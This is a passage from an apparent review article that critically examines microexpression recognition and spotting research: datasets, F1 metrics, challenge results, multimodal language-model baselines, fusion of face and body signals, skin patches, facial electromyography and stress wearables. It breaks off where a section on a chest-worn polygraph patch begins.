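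Recognition programs now label more than 80% of clips correctly on some datasets, but these scores are of little use for predicting how they would perform on continuous video. Every clip in a recognition test contains a microexpression, so the program cannot raise a false alarm, such as mistaking a blink or a spoken word for a microexpression. Fan, Yap and colleagues (2025), in *MEGC2025*, call recognition on its own unrealistic because it assumes somebody has already found the microexpression. Their paper set the tasks for that year's Micro-Expression Grand Challenge, a competition that tests programs on videos that are new to them.

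### How researchers make the data

Most public datasets use the same neutral-face method as Yan and colleagues, in which people try to keep their faces blank while watching emotional clips. Some early researchers instead asked people to mimic rapid expressions, but those movements did not reflect real emotions, according to Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) in *MMME*. The neutral-face method also differs from real life, where Ma and colleagues say microexpressions usually occur when people interact, and where people may hide a feeling behind a smile instead of a blank face. A job applicant, for example, would probably smile to hide a feeling while talking to an interviewer.

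Attempts to record more natural behaviour have run into practical problems. The MEVIEW dataset used poker games and television interviews, but yielded only 29 clips because the camera moved and changed angle so often. The CAS(ME)³ dataset includes interrogations after a mock crime. Participants had a reason to deceive, but the movements of ordinary speech often obscured their faint expressions.

Coders then go through the videos frame by frame, marking the onset, apex and offset (start, peak and end) of each microexpression and listing its action units. Yin, Butaslac and colleagues (2026) note in *Making the Invisible Visible* that this work is slow and costly, which helps explain why the datasets are small.

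Choosing an emotion label is harder. *Causal-Ex* (2025) explains that labels in one widely used dataset are based on action units, participants' own reports and the emotion each clip was meant to cause. Suppose a participant wrinkles her nose for a third of a second while watching a film of an infected wound, and later says it disgusted her. All three sources indicate disgust, so that is a reasonable label. If she made the same movement during a comedy and reported amusement, the coders would have to decide which source to trust. *Causal-Ex* acknowledges that it cannot rule out bias in how researchers collected the data.

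Because action units help determine the label, a program can score well just by learning the coders' rules. A more informative test would measure how well the program predicts labels based only on participants' private reports.

The table compares four datasets, using counts from Ma and colleagues. Some participants showed no microexpressions.

| Dataset | People | Clips | Frames per second | Most common label | Rarest label |
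|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASME II | 26 | 247 | 200 | "Others" (102) | Surprise (25) |
| SAMM | 32 | 159 | 200 | "Others" (84) | Sadness (3) |
| CAS(ME)³ | 247 | 1,109 | 30 | Disgust (281) | Happiness, sadness (64 each) |
| DFME | 671 | 7,526 | 200–500 | Disgust (2,528) | "Others" (251) |

The label counts for CAS(ME)³ cover only its largest part. DFME has about 30 times as many clips as CASME II, but it was also recorded from people keeping their faces neutral while watching videos, so its size does not make it more like an interview.

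The labels are badly unbalanced. More than half of the SAMM clips are labeled "others", a category for expressions that do not fit a named emotion. Only three show sadness, which is too few for a program to learn how sadness varies between people.

The clips are also unusually clear examples. According to *MOL* (2025), researchers selected the 255 clips in CASME II from nearly 3,000 facial movements. Testing a recognition program on CASME II leaves out the rejected movements, but a spotting program would constantly have to process movements like those.

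### From frames to an emotion label

The microexpressions that Yan and colleagues timed lasted 0.31 seconds on average, which is about 9 frames at 30 frames per second and 62 at 200. An ordinary webcam recording at 30 frames per second may therefore capture only four or five frames between onset and apex.

*SAC²-Net* (2026) describes a recognition program with a fairly typical series of steps:

1. **Face alignment.** Software locates the face, crops it and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, so that the eyes and mouth fall in roughly the same place in every clip.
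2. **Motion magnification.** The program compares the onset frame with the apex frame and exaggerates the difference by a factor of five. If a lip corner rose by 0.4 pixels, it would appear to rise by 2.
3. **Optical flow.** The program estimates how far each point on the face moved between the two frames, and in which direction. The result is a map of small arrows, with upward arrows at the lip corners for a smile.
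4. **Classification.** A neural network combines the magnified image with the map of arrows and chooses an emotion.

Optical flow usually starts from the assumption that a point on the skin keeps the same brightness as it moves:

I(x, y, onset) ≈ I(x + u, y + v, apex)

Here I is the brightness at a position in a frame, and the program searches for the horizontal movement u and vertical movement v that make the two sides match. A flickering lamp breaks the assumption because it changes the skin's brightness when the skin hasn't moved. Laboratories avoid this with steady lighting, but an interviewer's office may not have it. Magnification can exaggerate noise and slight head movements along with the expression.

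The network is first trained on macroexpressions, since examples of microexpressions are scarce. During training, it also learns from written descriptions of the action units in each clip. Two clips that show a lowered brow then count as partly similar, even if coders labelled them with different emotions. This helps, but it cannot remove the ambiguity, because a lowered brow occurs in both anger and disgust, and the rest of the face may barely move.

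The second and third steps also require knowing which frames contain the onset and the apex. Human coders had already marked those frames for these tests, but in a live interview another program would have to find them first.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Because accuracy can mislead when labels are unbalanced, researchers often report unweighted F1, another name for the macro-F1 that Mazza and colleagues used. For each emotion, they count the clips the program labelled correctly (true positives, TP), the clips it wrongly gave that label (false positives, FP) and the clips of that emotion it missed (false negatives, FN), and calculate:

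F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

They then take the plain average over all emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1.

In a hypothetical set of 100 clips, 80 are negative, 10 positive and 10 surprised. Program A labels every clip negative. Program B correctly labels 64 negative clips, 8 positive ones and 8 surprised ones. It mislabels 8 negative clips as positive and 8 as surprised, and it mislabels the remaining 2 positive and 2 surprised clips as negative.

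| | Accuracy | F1, negative | F1, positive | F1, surprise | Unweighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Program B | 80% | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The two programs have the same accuracy, but only Program B can recognise more than one kind of emotion.

### Recognition scores

SAC²-Net's scores, published in June 2026, were the best or close to the best in its comparison with earlier programs. The researchers used subject-independent tests, repeatedly training the program on all but one person and testing it on that person, except on DFME, which has fixed training and test clips.

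| Dataset | Emotion categories | Unweighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CASME II | 3 | 0.97 |
| CASME II | 5 | 0.88 |
| SAMM | 3 | 0.89 |
| SAMM | 5 | 0.82 |
| CAS(ME)³ | 4 | 0.72 |
| CAS(ME)³ | 7 | 0.57 |
| DFME, first test set | 7 | 0.53 |
| DFME, second test set | 7 | 0.51 |

The highest score, 0.97, comes from sorting the clips into positive, negative and surprise. The negative category groups fear, anger and disgust together. With seven categories on the larger datasets, the score falls to between 0.51 and 0.57. This is well above guessing, but the program would often name the wrong emotion even after someone had found the microexpression.

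Small differences in rank mean little. On five-category CASME II, SAC²-Net classified 88.34% of clips correctly and the next-best model 88.26%, a gap equivalent to a fifth of one clip. Design choices mattered much more. Giving SAC²-Net two fusion modules instead of three lowered its unweighted F1 on that test from 0.88 to 0.80.

Recognition is much less reliable when the training and test clips come from different datasets. After training on CASME II, SAC²-Net correctly labelled 56.5% of the clips in SMIC, a set of 164 clips from 16 people. The best earlier program in the comparison labelled 47.1% correctly. When SAC²-Net was trained on SAMM instead, its accuracy was 52.2%. Calling every SMIC clip negative would have been right 42.7% of the time. When the training data included other people from SMIC, SAC²-Net reached an unweighted F1 of 0.84 on the same three categories.

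Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2026), in *STAG*, attribute such failures to programs learning features specific to one dataset, such as its lighting, camera, frame rate or mix of ethnic groups. Footage from an employer's webcam would differ from the training data in most of these ways.

One response is to train software on conversations. For *Trimodal Context-Aware Micro-Expression Recognition in Real-World Conversations*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 191 microexpressions from seven online games of Werewolf, in which players hide their roles and try to expose one another. When the face alone is not enough for a confident classification, their program also uses the player's voice, the words spoken and the preceding turn in the conversation. It reached 85.9% accuracy and an unweighted F1 of 0.83 on people who were not in its training data.

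Playing Werewolf is more like an interview than watching films in silence is, and the players had real reasons to conceal things. But the dataset covers only 16 people, and the program still received clips that coders had cut out. Coders assigned the labels by judging public videos, and nobody asked the players what they had felt. About half of the clips are labelled "surprise". Raised eyebrows can signal surprise, but people also raise them to emphasise a point or question what someone has said.

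### Spotting scores

Microexpressions take up very little of a long video. The largest part of CAS(ME)³ contains 1,300 videos, which last 98 seconds on average according to the MEGC (2025) website, or about 35 hours in total. These videos contain 860 labelled microexpressions, about one every two and a half minutes. Even if each lasted half a second, they would occupy only 0.34% of the recording. Researchers therefore score the detected events with F1 instead of measuring accuracy frame by frame.

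*Boosting Micro-Expression Analysis via Prior-Guided Video-Level Regression* (Guo, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that won the 2025 challenge's combined spotting and recognition task. The program calculates optical flow for key regions of the face throughout the video. A neural network then estimates the probability that a microexpression is occurring in each frame. From a peak in this probability, the program extends an interval forwards and backwards until the probability stays below a threshold for two frames in a row. The threshold rises once the interval exceeds the usual length of a microexpression, so extending it further requires a higher probability.

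Competitions usually count a detection as correct if its overlap with the labelled interval is at least half of the total time covered by both. Suppose a microexpression lasts 10 frames and the program marks 10 frames but starts three frames late. The two intervals share 7 frames out of 13, or 54%, so the detection is correct. If the program starts four frames late, they share 6 out of 14, or 43%. That counts as both a missed microexpression and a false alarm, although at 30 frames per second the program was only 0.13 seconds late. Some of the low scores therefore reflect imprecise timing rather than a complete failure to detect the microexpression.

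The challenge's hidden test consisted of 30 long videos, 20 from CAS(ME)³ and 10 from SAMM. Fan and colleagues ran an older program as a baseline. On the SAMM videos, it found 6 microexpressions, missed 202 and raised 217 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.03. The winning program scored only 0.10 on the CAS(ME)³ videos and 0.09 on the SAMM ones. The runner-up scored 0.07 on CAS(ME)³ and 0.12 on SAMM. A program would score 0.10, for example, if it missed nine out of ten microexpressions and nine out of ten of its detections were false.

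The winner's recognition scores were much higher, at 0.65 and 0.67, but they covered only the microexpressions it had spotted correctly. The program had to sort these into three categories, and the organisers excluded clips labelled "others" from this step. The final score is the spotting score multiplied by the recognition score, which gives about 0.06 for each group of videos. Even if the program had labelled every spotted microexpression correctly, the final score would have been only about 0.10.

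On public data, the same program had achieved a spotting F1 of 0.10 on CAS(ME)³ and 0.29 on SAMM's long videos, higher than the earlier methods in its comparison. The drop from 0.29 to 0.09 on hidden SAMM videos suggests that the public score was too optimistic. The hidden videos may also have been different, since they averaged about 21 microexpressions each, compared with about one in each public video.

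Macroexpressions are usually easier to spot than microexpressions. One older program compared in *Point-Supervised Facial Expression Spotting with Gaussian-Based Instance-Adaptive Intensity Modeling* (2025) had an F1 of 0.38 for macroexpressions and 0.04 for microexpressions in the same dataset. Guo, Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *ME-TST+* that deep learning does not consistently outperform traditional methods at spotting, although it dominates recognition. Their program uses its recognition network to help reject blinks that its spotting network has wrongly flagged as microexpressions.

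In a 30-minute job interview, an applicant who showed microexpressions at the rate found in CAS(ME)³ would produce about 12. A program that missed nine in ten of them, and was wrong in nine out of ten detections, would find about one and raise about 11 false alarms. The interviewer could not tell which detection was real. The true figures could be better or worse, because applicants are not watching emotional films and they talk, which makes spotting harder.

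### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models can answer written questions about images and video. Instead of training a program for one task, a user could show such a model a video and ask how many microexpressions it contains. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MEGC2026*, tested two small models, Qwen2.5VL-3B and Qwen3VL-4B, as baselines for the 2026 challenge.

Without extra training, both models scored an unweighted F1 of 0.26 when classifying 24 short clips as positive, negative or surprise. A program that gave every clip the same label would also score 0.26 if that label were correct for 15 of the 24. With six specific emotions, the models scored 0.06 and 0.08.

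Extra training on microexpressions raised the first model's three-category score to 0.33 but left the second's at 0.26. After training, the second model's written answers resembled the reference answers much more closely, so its explanations sounded more expert even though it classified emotions no more accurately. This could mislead an interviewer who judged the model by its explanations.

On 30 long videos, the models' microexpression counts were off by an average of 6.6 to 8 per video. Extra training slightly increased one model's counting error. The models did little better than chance at distinguishing microexpressions from macroexpressions.

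These results are weak, but the models have only three and four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and Fan and colleagues trained them for the long videos on recordings of only ten people. The scores therefore don't show the best that larger models or the challenge entrants could do. In the 2025 tests, the smaller model usually sorted emotions into three categories better when it received the onset, apex and offset frames instead of evenly spaced ones. This suggests one way to improve the results, though a person or program would first have to find those frames.

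### Can facial tracking spot an unhappy marriage?

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that facial tracking could distinguish happy marriages from unhappy ones. Prada (2026), in *Researchers Use AI Facial Tracking To Spot Unhappy Marriages*, traces the claim to a *PLOS One* paper by a team at Binghamton University. StudyFinds' *AI Facial Tracking Could Help Spot Troubled Marriages, Study Finds* (2026) names Malak Fora as the lead researcher. The Russian news site Medical Insider (2026) reports that the paper appeared on 1 October.

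Researchers filmed 27 married couples talking about personal topics. Software measured 20 facial movements, such as raised eyebrows and tightened cheeks, 25 times per second. It then calculated how closely the partners' movements rose and fell together in 40-second stretches. Happier couples' expressions converged at emotional moments and diverged at others.

As Prada describes it, the study's software measured coordination between two faces, which can come entirely from ordinary smiles. He calls the facial movements "micro-movements", but the software did not look for microexpressions, meaning brief expressions that contradicted what a spouse was trying to show. A microexpression would take up at most about 12 of the 1,000 frames in each 40-second stretch.

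Prada writes that the software separated happy from unhappy couples "far more cleanly" than traditional statistical methods, but he gives no effect size, which would measure how far apart the two groups were. The most informative result he mentions is that the software at one point misclassified half of the happy couples as unhappy.

With 20 movements and only 27 couples, some patterns could also arise by chance. If the researchers tested each movement separately at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect one to appear significant even if none was related to marital happiness. The report that happy spouses often closed their eyes at the same moment especially needs confirmation in new couples, because nobody can explain it.

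The broader idea has some independent support. *The Dance of Smiles* (2024) found that smiles were, on average, more closely synchronised in 30 couples who were not in distress than in 31 who were seeking treatment.

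## Does combining the face with body signals reveal more?

Video alone misses most microexpressions and raises many false alarms, while a body sensor registers arousal without showing its cause. Combining the two might compensate for these weaknesses. If the job applicant's brow drops for a third of a second and her palms start to sweat two seconds later, the two events together suggest a suppressed emotion more strongly than either would alone.

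Suppose one in ten of a video program's detections is a real microexpression, and a sweat response follows 60% of the real ones but only 20% of the false alarms. Out of 100 detections, the response would follow 6 of the 10 real microexpressions and 18 of the 90 false alarms. Keeping only those 24 detections would raise the share that are real from 10% to 25%, but discard 4 real ones. The benefit depends on false alarms rarely coinciding with sweating. In an interview, the two might often coincide, because answering an awkward question moves the face and can also make an honest person sweat.

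*Using Facial Micro-Expressions in Combination With EEG and Physiological Signals* gives another reason to measure the body, which is that physiological signals "cannot be faked". This is too strong, since people can change their heart rate by holding their breath, tensing their legs or doing mental arithmetic. But most people would probably find it harder to fake a convincing heart rate than a smile.

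### Matching fast and slow signals

A microexpression is usually over before the sweat glands respond. The heart can react sooner, but measuring a change in heart rate takes several beats. Researchers therefore pair each facial movement with a longer stretch of the recording of body signals. That stretch has to be long enough to capture the sweat response but short enough to exclude reactions to later events.

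Software commonly combines the signals in one of two ways. In feature-level fusion, it puts all the measurements, such as how far the brow moved and how much the pulse rose, into one list and trains a single classifier on it. The classifier can learn that a lowered brow means something different when the pulse is racing, but it needs examples of such combinations, and microexpression datasets are small. In decision-level fusion, each signal has its own classifier and the software combines their outputs. This works better when a sensor is missing but makes it harder to learn how the signals interact.

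Ma and colleagues used decision-level fusion on MMME, the dataset they built to study microexpressions together with brain and body signals. One classifier analyses the face, another the brain, and five more the pulse, the heart's electrical activity, breathing, skin temperature and skin conductance. Each votes for one emotion. The score for emotion j is:

S_j = Σ_i p_ij c_ij

Here c_ij is 1 if classifier i votes for emotion j and 0 otherwise, and p_ij is that classifier's accuracy for that emotion. The emotion with the highest score is the final prediction.

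More accurate classifiers therefore count for more, but the formula treats the votes as separate evidence even when they come from the same source. Suppose the face classifier votes for disgust with a weight of 0.57, while the two heart classifiers each vote for fear with a weight of 0.30. Fear wins by 0.60 to 0.57, although both votes for it are based on the same heartbeats. Ma and colleagues trained and tested each classifier to find its accuracy. If they took the weights from the same clips that they used for the final score, that score would be too high.

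### The MMME recordings

Ma and colleagues recorded 75 adults aged 21 to 40. They had chosen 42 video clips, six for each of seven emotions, from a pool of 320 with the help of 20 independent raters. Participants tried to keep a neutral face during each clip, then reported which emotion they had felt, how pleasant it was and how strong it was. Throughout the session, a camera filmed them at 150 frames per second, and 64 scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). A shared trigger synchronised the camera, the EEG and the body sensors.

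Participants kept forgetting to control their faces, even though lapses reduced their pay. An experimenter therefore watched each participant live and flashed a reminder on a small screen when the face relaxed or the head moved too much. The reminders probably improved control, but they could also startle or annoy participants, and Ma and colleagues don't describe excluding the bodily recordings around these moments.

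Coders found 634 microexpressions, about one for every five clips a person watched. They also found 2,841 macroexpressions, so when people failed to keep a neutral face, the expression usually lasted longer than half a second. The definition of a microexpression was fairly broad, since it included any expression that peaked within a quarter of a second, even if it lasted longer than half a second in total.

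Coders marked a lowered brow most often, 357 times, followed by tightened lip corners, 165 times. The paper's text lists raised brows and pulled-up lip corners as the most common movements, but its counts contradict this. Some of the lowered brows may have come from the effort of keeping a straight face.

The paper gives three totals for the number of trials, where a trial is one person watching one clip: 2,814, 2,890 and 4,200. Seventy-five people watching 42 clips each would make 3,150 trials. Discarded recordings could explain the two lower totals, but not 4,200.

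### What happened to the body around a microexpression?

Ma and colleagues inspected the recordings by eye and saw no abrupt change when a microexpression occurred. They also compared the bodily signals before and after the microexpression's apex, using windows of 3, 5, 10 and 15 seconds. The table shows the results for mean heart rate, which they could not calculate for the 3-second window. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed.

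| Window | Before (beats a minute) | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 72.5 | 73.2 | 0.021 |
| 10 seconds | 72.8 | 72.9 | 0.80 |
| 15 seconds | 73.0 | 73.0 | 0.97 |

The heart rate increase of 0.7 beats a minute in the 5-second windows may be real. An increase that lasted only a few seconds would appear smaller in longer averages. In the 3-second windows, the average interval between heartbeats shortened from 835 to 822 milliseconds, which corresponds to a rise from about 72 to 73 beats a minute.

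However, heart rate was only one of 48 features. Ma and colleagues ran 186 tests across the four windows, and about nine would give p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone. They mention no correction for this. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00027, and the p-value for heart rate is far above that.

Chance is unlikely to explain all 37 significant results that the paper lists for the three shorter windows, since about seven would be expected by chance. But many of the features measure nearly the same thing. Eight of the 12 significant results in the 3-second windows describe the intervals between a few heartbeats, including their average, median, minimum and maximum. If those intervals shortened by chance, several tests would be significant together. Each person also contributed more than eight microexpressions on average, and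 an ordinary paired t-test does not account for the similarity between reactions from the same person.

Some of the skin conductance results are odd. Average conductance fell after the apex, by about 4% in the 10-second windows and 7% in the 15-second ones, although rising arousal should have increased it. These were among the strongest effects in the study. Conductance may have drifted down slowly as people settled after the tense part of a clip. In the 5-second windows, the number of skin conductance responses increased from 3.6 to 4.4. But that is at least 43 to 53 responses a minute, more than twice the plausible maximum of 20 that van Lier and colleagues give, so the software probably counted noise as responses.

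Even a reliable average change would not show that the body and the face reveal the same hidden emotion. Ma and colleagues chose clips with intense moments, and a sudden scream on the soundtrack could quicken viewers' pulses whether or not their faces moved. A better comparison would use people who watched the same moment without showing a microexpression. If their hearts sped up just as much, the faster pulse would be a response to the clip and would add no information about the people whose faces moved.

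A shift of 0.7 beats a minute is almost useless for reading one person. Heart rates had a standard deviation of about 7, so an observer guessing from a single 5-second reading whether it came before or after a microexpression would be right about 52% of the time. Comparing each reading with the same person's earlier one helps only a little. If the changes followed a bell curve and the test used between 200 and 634 microexpressions, its result implies that heart rate rose in about 54% to 57% of cases. The shift is also much smaller than the error of Google's phone camera system in daily life, which was 4.6 beats a minute.

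### Does fusion improve recognition?

Ma and colleagues next tested whether brain and body signals could help identify the emotion in a microexpression that coders had already found. The classifiers received 10 seconds of these signals, centred on the apex. The last row of the table shows the accuracy of giving all 634 microexpressions the most common label, which is "disgust" in the first column and "negative" in the second.

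| Signals | Accuracy, seven emotions | Accuracy, three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 47.6% | 75.0% |
| Brain (EEG) | 42.2% | 69.1% |
| Heart, pulse, breathing and skin | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| All combined | 49.4% | 77.5% |
| Most common label every time | 25.7% | 68.9% |

Adding all the other signals to the face raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for seven emotions and 2.5 points for three categories, or about 11 and 16 more microexpressions classified correctly out of 634. The scores had standard deviations of 3.2 to 5.7 points. Ma and colleagues call the improvement significant but report no statistical test. Unweighted F1 also rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40 for seven emotions and from 0.71 to 0.73 for three categories.

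Body signals alone were weak predictors. With three categories, classifiers using only these signals did worse than labeling every microexpression negative, although they may have given up some accuracy on negative emotions to detect the rarer ones.

It is also unclear whether the body signals contributed anything to the combined result, because the paper does not report a test of the face and body without the brain. The largest gain it mentions was in recognising surprise, which rose from 39.7% to 46.8%, and surprise was one of the emotions recognised better from EEG than from video. So most of the improvement could have come from the scalp electrodes, which an interviewer would find much harder to use than a wristband. Scalp electrodes also pick up electrical activity from the forehead muscles. Ma and colleagues used software to remove this interference, but if any remained, the EEG was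 partly measuring the face again.

### Using the heart to reject false alarms

Fusion might be more useful for spotting microexpressions, where false alarms are the main problem and nobody has to name the emotion. According to Ma and colleagues, Gupta and co-workers had earlier estimated heart rate from the same video as the face, found that it fluctuated more during microexpressions, and used this to separate real ones from plausible false alarms. But facial movement disturbs a pulse measured by camera, so a cheek twitch could produce an apparent jump in heart rate. The two signals would then not be independent.

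Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the heart with electrodes. They found that heart rate was climbing faster than its average for the clip at the apex of 464 of the 634 microexpressions (73%). They don't say how often this happened at randomly chosen moments, so it is hard to judge how distinctive it is.

They then built a filter that keeps a detection only if heart rate is climbing faster than average. It improved precision, the share of detections that were real, for all five spotting programs they tried. For the best program, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.48 and F1 from 0.37 to 0.40. For another, F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.36.

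These gains are difficult to believe. The filter can only delete detections, and 27% of the real microexpressions failed its test, so it should have deleted roughly a quarter of the correct detections along with the false ones. Yet recall, the share of real microexpressions that a program finds, was identical to four decimal places with and without the filter for all five programs.

The difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion. If the filter raised precision as reported but removed 27% of the correct detections, the best program's recall would fall from 0.41 to 0.30 and its F1 from 0.42 to 0.37, so the filter would have made spotting worse. The F1 of 0.42 is calculated from the program's precision and recall without the filter. The paper reports 0.37 for the same unfiltered program, perhaps because it averaged over participants.

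### When sweat and speech did not help

The CAS(ME)³ dataset includes skin conductance and speech as well as video. Ma and colleagues report that adding either signal to a recognition program "did not meet expectations". They suggest that the signals may have been too noisy, and that speech may not capture what a microexpression shows. Adding depth images, which record how far each point on the face is from the camera, did help the program.

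Poor signal cleaning may partly explain the skin conductance result. But even a clean recording would do little to help a program distinguish between emotions that make people sweat by similar amounts. Depth images, by contrast, capture facial movement more fully, and coders use that movement to assign the labels.

### A skin patch and the "poker face"

A device from Pennsylvania State University attracted more attention than any of these datasets. The Popular Science article *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)* (DeGeurin, 2025) reports that the device identified the correct emotional response 89% of the time and describes it as able to decode "even the most advanced poker face".

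*Stretchable, Rechargeable, Multimodal Hybrid Electronics for Decoupled Sensing toward Emotion Detection* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stretchable patch about the size of a plaster, which a researcher wore on his cheek. It measures strain in two directions, temperature, humidity, heart rate and blood oxygen. The main engineering problem was keeping these measurements separate. Stretching a temperature sensor can change its reading, for example, so a smile might look like a change in temperature. The patch uses thin layers of metal, folded and cut into waves, so that its sensors can bend and stretch without interfering with one another. It sends the data wirelessly to a phone or the cloud, where a doctor could look at it.

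According to the university's announcement, eight people provided training data by acting out six facial expressions 100 times each. The system classified acted expressions correctly about 96% of the time. The 89% figure comes from a separate test in which participants watched video clips meant to evoke particular emotions. This test is more relevant because the emotions were at least partly real, but watching a clip is different from hiding a reaction to it.

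It is therefore unclear how the system would handle a real poker face. Yuan and colleagues describe their neural network as recognising facial expressions, and a patch on the cheek stretches when the face moves. If the wearer kept a blank face, much of that information would disappear. The system would then have to rely on heart rate, temperature and sweat, which are much worse at distinguishing emotions. To support the headline, the researchers would have to show that the patch still identified the emotion when new wearers kept a straight face.

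DeGeurin quotes Yuan as hoping that the patch will help people who are not fully honest about their mental health "with others or even themselves". For that use, the patch would also need to be tested against a measure such as a clinical interview, because a brief reaction to a film clip does not measure how someone has been coping for the past month.

### Electrodes on the face

Another approach is to pair video of a facial movement with electromyography, which records the muscles directly. *High-resolution surface electromyographic activities of facial muscles* notes that Ekman and Friesen doubted in 1976 that electrodes on the skin could distinguish the many visible movements of the face, but later recordings with more electrodes have reliably separated actions such as closing the eyes and pursing the lips.

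Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Could Micro-Expressions be Quantified?*, used this method to measure how strong microexpressions are. They attached electrodes over seven muscles on the left side of the face and kept the right side clear for the camera. Thirty-five participants first contracted each muscle as hard as they could to set a personal maximum, then watched 24 emotional clips while trying to keep a neutral face.

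The 233 microexpressions averaged 8.1% of the maximum contraction, compared with 23.1% for the 147 macroexpressions. Li and colleagues conclude that microexpressions have an intensity of roughly 7% to 9.2% and last 307 to 327 milliseconds, but those ranges describe the uncertainty in the average intensity and duration. Individual microexpressions varied far more, with a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points for intensity, so a program could not use the 7% to 9.2% range to decide whether a movement is a microexpression.

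Participants also had to press a key whenever they noticed an expression slipping out. They did so for only 17 of the microexpressions (7%), which Li and colleagues take as evidence that people are unaware of them. But a missing key press is weak evidence that someone was unaware, because participants also failed to press the key for 108 of the 147 macroexpressions (73%), which lasted more than a second on average. Some may have noticed a movement but been too absorbed in the film to report it. The lower reporting rate for microexpressions still fits the idea that they are harder to notice.

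After each clip, participants rated how well they had controlled their faces, and microexpressions were relatively more common when they felt in control. Li and colleagues took this to mean that people can suppress macroexpressions but not microexpressions. Good control could also shorten an expression, turning a potential macroexpression into a microexpression. That would support the tug-of-war theory, but it would also mean that microexpressions result partly from successful control.

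The experiment could not show that electrodes reveal expressions that a camera misses, because a coder first identified visible expressions in the video and the team then looked for matching muscle signals. They found no matching signal for 21 of the 406 expressions, probably because the movement occurred on the other side of the face or in a muscle without an electrode. To find expressions invisible to the camera, researchers would have to start with the muscle signals and work out which came from emotion, since electrodes also pick up non-emotional movements, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

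For now, the clearest benefit is in preparing datasets. *The Bigger the Better?* notes that labelling action units by hand takes more than an hour per minute of video. In a small trial by Li and colleagues, an experienced coder needed about five minutes to time the single expression in a video without muscle signals, and less than two minutes with them. A novice was also much faster with the signals, but the trial had only these two coders, and they worked on different videos with and without the signals.

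Li and colleagues also wrote a program that marks the start and end of an expression from the muscle signal. It found an interval in 372 of 380 recordings. Each recording was a short segment known to contain an expression, so the test could not measure false alarms. The program's start and end times were off by about 0.2 seconds on average, a large error for a movement lasting a third of a second.

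### Can muscle signals identify a concealed emotion?

In Israel, Granoviter, Cerf and Hanein (2024), in *Leaked expressions captured with wearable high-resolution facial electromyography*, demonstrated that a new type of surface electrode can record faint, highly localised expressions. They suggest that the method could outperform computer vision and human coders, and might lead to better lie detectors. But they demonstrated only that the method can measure the movement, not that it can identify the cause.

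Work on smiles shows how electrodes might help detect concealed emotion. A polite smile and a spontaneous one can look alike, so researchers compare which muscles contract, how strongly and in what order. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Perusquía-Hernández and co-workers detected rapid, subtle smiles with a wearable device. The same group later compared how well electrodes and computer vision distinguish posed smiles from spontaneous ones, and found that the electrodes picked up activity the camera could not detect.

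A 1992 review, *Unobservable Facial Actions and Emotion*, also reports that facial muscle activity differs slightly when expressions are deliberate, and that it varies with how social the situation is and how intense and pleasant the emotion is. The applicant might therefore smile differently at an interviewer than at a screen even if she felt the same. If electrodes showed that her smile was deliberate, she could be hiding fear or boredom, or being polite.

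The highest accuracy in this area comes from *The intricate dance of emotions and psychophysiology* (*PeerJ Computer Science*, 2026). Singh, Sharma and colleagues recorded muscle signals with an inexpensive sensor and microcontroller, related them to action units, and trained two neural networks to classify emotions. The networks were 97.6% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers present their method as a reliable way to validate microexpressions.

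Muscle signals and facial action units measure the same movement, so close agreement between them is expected and confirms only that a muscle contracted. It would be evidence of a hidden emotion only if the emotion label came from a separate source, such as a private report, and the participants were hiding what they felt. The accuracy would also need to hold for people whose recordings were not used to train the networks, because electrode position and face shape vary between people.

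*Expressure* (Zhou, Ghose and Lukowicz, 2020) tested a simpler device, a headband with sewn-in pressure sensors that detect forehead movements, and reported much lower accuracy. Twenty students copied expressions from photographs and held each one for two seconds. The headband distinguished raised, lowered and neutral eyebrows 82% of the time (33% by chance), but identified the right one of seven full expressions only 38% of the time (14% by chance). It could not sense the mouth, which limits the comparison with electrodes. The students were also posing expressions rather than trying to hide them, and they held each one much longer than a microexpression lasts.

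### People who hide their emotions and people who don't

Few of these experiments compare people who are hiding an emotion with people who are free to show it. *Detecting Differences Between Concealed and Unconcealed Emotions Using iMotions EMOTIENT* describes a small test that did. It appears on the website of iMotions, a company that sells software for analysing faces and body signals. Fourteen people watched seven videos meant to evoke different emotions, and half the participants were told to conceal their reactions. The software measured the percentage of time each emotion appeared on their faces. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.07).

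Concealment may well have had a large effect that the test was too small to confirm, so the result does not show that hidden emotions still showed and the software detected them. With seven people in each group, an ordinary comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large. A p-value of 0.07 from such a comparison would correspond to a difference of about one standard deviation. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same reliability would take about 64 people in each group.

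The test equipment included pulse and skin conductance sensors, but the published comparison covers only the face. If concealment had reduced facial expression while the body still responded differently to each video, that would have been direct evidence for combining face and body signals.

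## Can a wearable detect stress that a person has not noticed or cannot report?

Unlike someone who is hiding a feeling, an office worker whose pulse climbs through an afternoon of deadlines may not know she is stressed, so a wristband could help her notice. A newborn in intensive care may feel acute distress but cannot report it. Engineers sometimes offer one device for both problems, but the two require different evidence. Researchers can compare the sensor's readings with what the office worker says she feels, both at the time and later, but they cannot check a newborn's readings this way.

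### A polygraph on the chest

In May 2026, a team led by John Rogers at Northwestern University published a paper in *Science Advances* on a wireless patch that measures much the same signals as a polygraph. According to Northwestern University's *Wearable Polygraph Detects Hidden Stress*, paediatricians at a Chicago children's hospital had asked for a way to track babies' stress throughout a hospital stay without testing blood or saliva.

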